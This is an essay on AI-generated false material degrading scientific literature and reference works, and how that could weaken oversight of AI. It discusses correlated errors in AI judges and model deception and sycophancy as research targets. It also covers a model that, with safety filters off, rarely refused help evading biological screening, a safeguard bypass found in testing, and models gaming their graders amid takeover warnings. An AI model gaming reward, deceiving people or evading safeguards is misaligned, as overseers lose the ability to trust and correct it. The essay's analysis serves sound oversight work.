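The four features also describe errors from before AI, such as the false confidence about amyloid in muscle disease. No single citation created that confidence, presumably few of the researchers meant to mislead anyone, the harm fell on the whole field, and the neglect of critical papers made the error harder to notice. The features therefore distinguish this harm from most other AI harms, but they do not show that AI created it.

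The problem is older than AI, but so are fraud, discrimination and weapons, and every major list of AI risks includes them. Higher volume can also change how a problem develops. If journals can correct only a fixed number of papers a year, an increase in flawed papers could turn a manageable backlog into one that keeps growing. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened across science as a whole.

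A different objection is that damaged knowledge mainly makes other harms worse. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Trust and Safety* (2026) says disinformation seems to be the risk that worsens all the others it lists. On this view, a bad treatment guideline harms patients, a bad forecast harms farmers, and a separate category for damaged knowledge would count the same losses twice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also treats threats to the information ecosystem as a multiplier of other dangers, but notes that some scholars consider these threats an existential risk in their own right.

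Double counting is a good reason not to add this harm to a total of deaths or dollars, but a weaker reason to leave it off a list of things to manage. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated competition between AI developers 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. Competition causes harm almost entirely by making other failures more likely, but including it still makes the list more useful.

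Critics can also point to earlier false alarms. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and a small minority of people consumed most of it, so its spread depended more on demand than on supply. This matches the weak evidence from Dolezal and colleagues, who found no increase in false claims in months with more AI text. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also acknowledges that little empirical evidence exists on how gradual AI risks develop. Its randomized trials measure AI's effects on individual users, so they bear on whether people lose skills but not on the state of the literature.

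Simon and colleagues' argument about demand applies only partly to reference works. People may seek out a political rumor because it suits them, but a researcher who comes across a nonexistent paper on gut bacteria was looking for a real one. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat the number of bad papers as a measure of harm.

Alarm can also do damage. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if readers came to believe that encyclopedias and journals were hopelessly polluted, they might stop using them and contributing to them. Fewer volunteers would then check the entries, which would make the belief more accurate.

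The harm would also be smaller if people mostly used sources that remain clean. Some evidence supports this objection. AI text is rarer on government, university and well-connected websites, and the most influential medical journals contain fewer invented references. But careful readers, such as a doctor with an unusual case or an editor writing about a beetle, also need obscure sources. Chatbots may also cite sources that their users would have avoided, as the many citations to Grokipedia suggest. Clean sources are therefore likely to protect everyday readers more than specialists.

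This harm's course over time and its remedies make a better case for a separate category than its causes or victims, which don't clearly set it apart. The number of errors can grow even if every model improves, and someone has to maintain the sources as well as fix the models.

### What difference does the label make?

If regulators treat false material as a malfunction, they will mainly ask developers to make models more accurate. If they treat it as misuse, they will look for fraudsters and ban their accounts. If they treat it as an old problem of research quality, journals, universities and funders will have to deal with it. All three approaches are useful, but none makes anyone responsible for measuring whether the shared record is getting better or worse.

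Under European law, whether this harm is treated as a platform problem or an AI problem can change who has to act. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, while the AI Act regulates AI systems. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that false AI output fits two of the Digital Services Act's categories of systemic risk when it appears on a platform. The AI Act fits less well. A code of practice under the act recognizes such output as a potential systemic risk, but the act's rules for general-purpose models are hard to apply to it, and many ordinary chatbots fall outside the act's list of high-risk uses. A search engine that displays a false statement may therefore have clearer duties than the company whose model produced it.

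Treating this degradation as a distinct kind of harm would not justify halting a model's development. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes limits that developers should not cross, but notes that misinformation comes from basic capabilities and may not require the same halt as other dangerous capabilities. For example, a model that can write a convincing literature review can also write a fake one. No single model would cross a clear line, since the damage depends on how many people use it and how well others check the results.

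Slow harms need a different kind of supervision. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control and international monitoring, similar to the rules on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across many banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that managing gradual loss of control would mostly have to happen where AI enters society, not inside the models.

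Kasirzadeh warns that separate lists and specialist communities already leave gaps in which dangers can build up unnoticed, and a new category could create one more isolated group. A sensible compromise would be to keep the existing categories for individual acts, so that authors, paper mills and developers remain responsible for what they do, and to use the new one for measuring the total harm. The body in charge of that measurement could repeat an audit every year with the same method. The existing audits of PubMed Central can't be compared to find a trend, because the teams checked different kinds of reference.

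## Could this decay weaken oversight of advanced AI?

Bad material in shared sources weakens oversight only if it reaches the people who decide what AI systems may do and changes their decisions. This could happen in several ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

| Pathway | Observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | AI models are poor judges of research proposals, and experts often disagree | Misjudged research has made an unsafe system look safe |
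| Government | Official reports have cited nonexistent studies | Such a reference has changed a decision about AI |
| AI checking AI | Different models often make the same mistakes | Polluted sources cause much of the overlap |
| Skill | People who had used AI did worse without it in trials | The experts who oversee AI are losing their judgment |

### Judging safety research

To show that a model is safe, a company has to choose which questions to study, which proposals to fund, and how to interpret the results. If papers and proposals multiply faster than experts can read them, hurried people or AI models will make more of these choices. The company may never run the test that would have exposed a problem.

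*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defenses that score well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt confident had rated one at least two points above the other. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

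Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models scored within that range, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. With so few pairs, the test can't reliably show which models judge proposals better.

The human result of 77% is also less impressive than it seems. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research. Discussing their disagreements did help people, partly because some had misread a proposal.

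Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite being warned not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall agreement rate of 60%, Fable 5 agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

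AI systems do much better when they can measure their own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept what worked. They found effective methods for all ten faults without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents could test and revise their methods many times, which probably explains part of their lead. Their methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

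Other studies find a similar divide between carrying out research and choosing what to research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing power each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and the models fell well short. This test penalizes good ideas that nobody else had, so it may understate the models' originality.

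Companies could automate much of the measurable work in safety research, but choosing what to measure would remain a bottleneck. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce badly misleading *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), even if AI agents don't sabotage anything. If a hundred experiments rest on the same mistaken assumption, people may count them as a hundred separate reasons for confidence when they amount to little more than one.

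The weakest part of this pathway is its connection to polluted sources. The experts and models in *TASTE* would have found the proposals just as hard to judge if every paper in the literature were sound. Pollution makes the job harder by adding papers to read and making citations less useful as a quick check. It has reached the field, since Goldman reported invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, where AI safety researchers also publish. But no known case connects a bad paper to the release of an unsafe model.

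### Official reports with invented references

Governments also act on reports that officials and consultants write. In May 2025, a US commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*, the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the more than 500 studies cited in the report did not exist. That is about 1.4%, above Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv and below their estimate for SSRN.

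The White House replaced the seven references within about a day. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that five of the replacements were completely different works and two were real studies by the same authors. The press secretary called the problems "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. *The Washington Post* found signs of AI use, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*.

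Dyer (2025) writes in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* that the corrected MAHA report contains new errors introduced by the corrections, and that several scientists whose real studies it cites say their work does not support its conclusions. These may be failures of verification.

A health department spokesperson told NOTUS that the substance of the report remained the same. If so, the conclusions did not depend on the invented references, which may have done little direct harm. But a commission that can replace its evidence within a day and keep every conclusion probably does not base its conclusions on the evidence. AI makes it easier to produce references for conclusions already reached, though it did not create that habit.

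Fortune (2025) describes another case, in which the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for a Canadian province's health department, which was short of nurses and doctors. In the report, Deloitte drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers. The firm said it stood by its recommendations and would make a small number of corrections.

The case of KPMG, a consulting firm, is closer to AI oversight because its October 2025 report was about how organizations use AI. In June 2026 GPTZero, which also screens conference papers, published a check of the report's 45 citations. According to Going Concern, five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 garbled real ones, and 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that four organizations, including the UK's National Health Service and Transport for London, called the report's claims about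 their use of AI untrue or misleading, and that KPMG withdrew it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's involvement remains unconfirmed.

The report had been public for more than seven months by then. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* quotes GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, who warns that people and AI systems reuse such reports because they trust the big firms. Tian's company sells checking software, but his concern is reasonable. An official drafting rules for AI in hospitals might well have relied on KPMG's account of the National Health Service. The organizations that KPMG described could refute its claims because they knew the facts, but often nobody is in that position when a claim about a scientific finding is false.

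Incident databases can also contain unchecked AI text. The OECD entry *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records that another large firm published four reports with fake footnotes or unverifiable claims. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated". It may be accurate, but a regulator who uses the database to track AI failures is relying partly on AI-written descriptions of them.

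Showing that an invented reference changed a decision requires evidence that officials relied on the sentence it supported and would otherwise have chosen differently. Officials rarely leave such a clear record. They also consider budgets, lobbying and legal advice, any of which may influence the decision more than a footnote does.

### AI checking AI

People increasingly cope with the volume of AI output by having other AI models check it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists some of the jobs that models now do as judges, such as grading tests, filtering training data, providing the scores that other models learn from, and monitoring how released systems behave. Checking one model with another works only if the checker tends to be right when the other model is wrong.

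Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two large collections of test results. In one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

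Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

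When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so a few of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on another test with clearer answers, the panel was still equivalent to only two independent votes. By a rougher estimate, human panels of about the same size were equivalent to four to six.

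Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues explain why by looking at how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one AI model checks another, and each accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% of the false claims. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% of the false claims if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they didn't. Cutting each model's error rate to 10% would help far more than switching families, lowering the shared error rate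 to 4.2% even for models from the same family. A developer who wants a reliable checker should therefore usually choose the most accurate model, whoever made it.

In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one can ask each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the method can't detect the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Training a model to be more consistent makes these undetected errors a larger share of those that remain.

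All these experiments had models judge fixed questions, not long pieces of research, and many of the models are now old. The experiments also don't show how much of the overlap in errors comes from shared sources. Models could make the same mistakes because their developers use similar training methods, or because some questions mislead almost anyone. But the invented eye disease shows that shared sources can be the cause, since a user who doubted one company's chatbot could have asked another company's and got the same answer.

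Circular checking is therefore a demonstrated weakness, but the role of polluted sources in it is clear only in particular cases. Checks such as running a program, taking a laboratory measurement or opening the cited document avoid much of the problem because they don't depend on another model's memory.

### Losing the ability to judge

People who rely on AI may become worse at noticing its mistakes because they get less practice at finding faults themselves. Yang and colleagues argue that people can hand over their thinking to AI in ways that earlier technologies did not allow.

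The randomized trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* support part of this argument. Because the trials assigned AI use at random, they can show that it caused people to give up sooner and do worse on their own. This is much stronger evidence than a survey in which heavy AI users report thinking less, since people who already dislike a task may use AI more.

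But trials of individual users can't show whether, over several years, a safety researcher loses the ability to judge an experiment, so this pathway is mostly conjecture until someone tests it. Experts might keep their skills through daily use, or lose them by handing over the tasks through which they learned them. Newcomers may be at greater risk because they haven't yet developed that judgment. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some junior reviewers to work without AI for a few years while others use it, then compare how well both groups find planted errors unaided.

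A decline in skill would also matter less if AI systems became reliable judges. The *TASTE* results suggest that they are not yet reliable, at least for research proposals, so people may be losing practice at the task before AI can take it over.

### Can direct tests replace the literature?

Oversight of advanced AI relies heavily on access to the models, and testers who can question a model directly do not need public sources to find out what it does. For example, the biosecurity organization SecureBio received access to an OpenAI model on October 26, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with a separate layer of safety filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards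 had refused throughout, so the tests led to a fix in a backup layer. SecureBio found the fault by testing the model directly, so fake papers would not have hidden it, however many there were.

Direct tests of models are a strong reason to doubt that pollution could disable oversight altogether, but they work only when testers get enough access and time. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, it found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute could not properly test the final version. Everyone else then had to rely on the company's account.

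Tests also contain knowledge that someone had to collect. A test of whether a model gives dangerous advice about biology needs an answer key, usually written from the scientific literature, but some keys now come from AI. Kohli chose an older test over its successor because some of the answers the newer one treats as correct come from other models, including answers on factual accuracy that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on. If both models were wrong, the test would mark a correct answer as a mistake.

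Direct tests are least useful for questions about future systems. A tester can find out whether today's model refuses a request, but not whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model. For that, people need theories, past results and arguments from published research, and *TASTE* found that both people and models struggle with these.

### Could AI improve oversight instead?

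AI may also strengthen the judgment of the people who oversee it. Yang and colleagues think it could be "an unprecedented lever" for improving how people form beliefs and reason, though they don't expect this to happen by default. An official who lacks a scientific adviser can already ask a chatbot to explain a technical paper, and the tools that find errors in manuscripts could screen government reports before publication. A routine reference check would have caught the nonexistent studies in the US children's health report.

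The net effect depends on what overseers need to know. AI is likely to help them most when a program or an experiment can confirm the answer, and less when the question requires judgment, such as whether an experiment tests the right danger. Overseers could therefore get more details right and still miss a large mistake in their assumptions.

### What if there are only three years?

Slow decay may seem unimportant if AI is about to cause a much larger disaster. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right, spending scarce effort on the condition of Wikipedia in 2040 would make little sense.

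This is a good argument against prioritizing the slowest pathways. Experts would not lose much of their judgment in three years, and an encyclopedia would not lose many of its editors. But someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in three still sees a two-in-three chance of living in a world that needs reliable sources for decades.

Some of the pressure already exists. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, and AI wrote many of the reviews at another leading machine learning conference. If companies must make their most important safety decisions within three years, they will rely on today's literature and today's overloaded reviewers. A short timeline also leaves less time to find a mistaken result before someone acts on it.

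Christiano's warning also rests partly on a problem of judgment. He worries that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of doing what people want. If the grader is another model with the same blind spots, training can reward errors the grader misses. This can happen within a single training run, so circular checking could be dangerous even on Christiano's timeline.

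People who expect only a few years should therefore focus on protections that work quickly. Governments could secure outside testers' access to the final version of a model. Companies could measure how often their AI judges miss planted errors, and have people check a random sample of the cases where all the judges agree. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those 319, errors that a person reading only the items where the judges disagreed would have missed.
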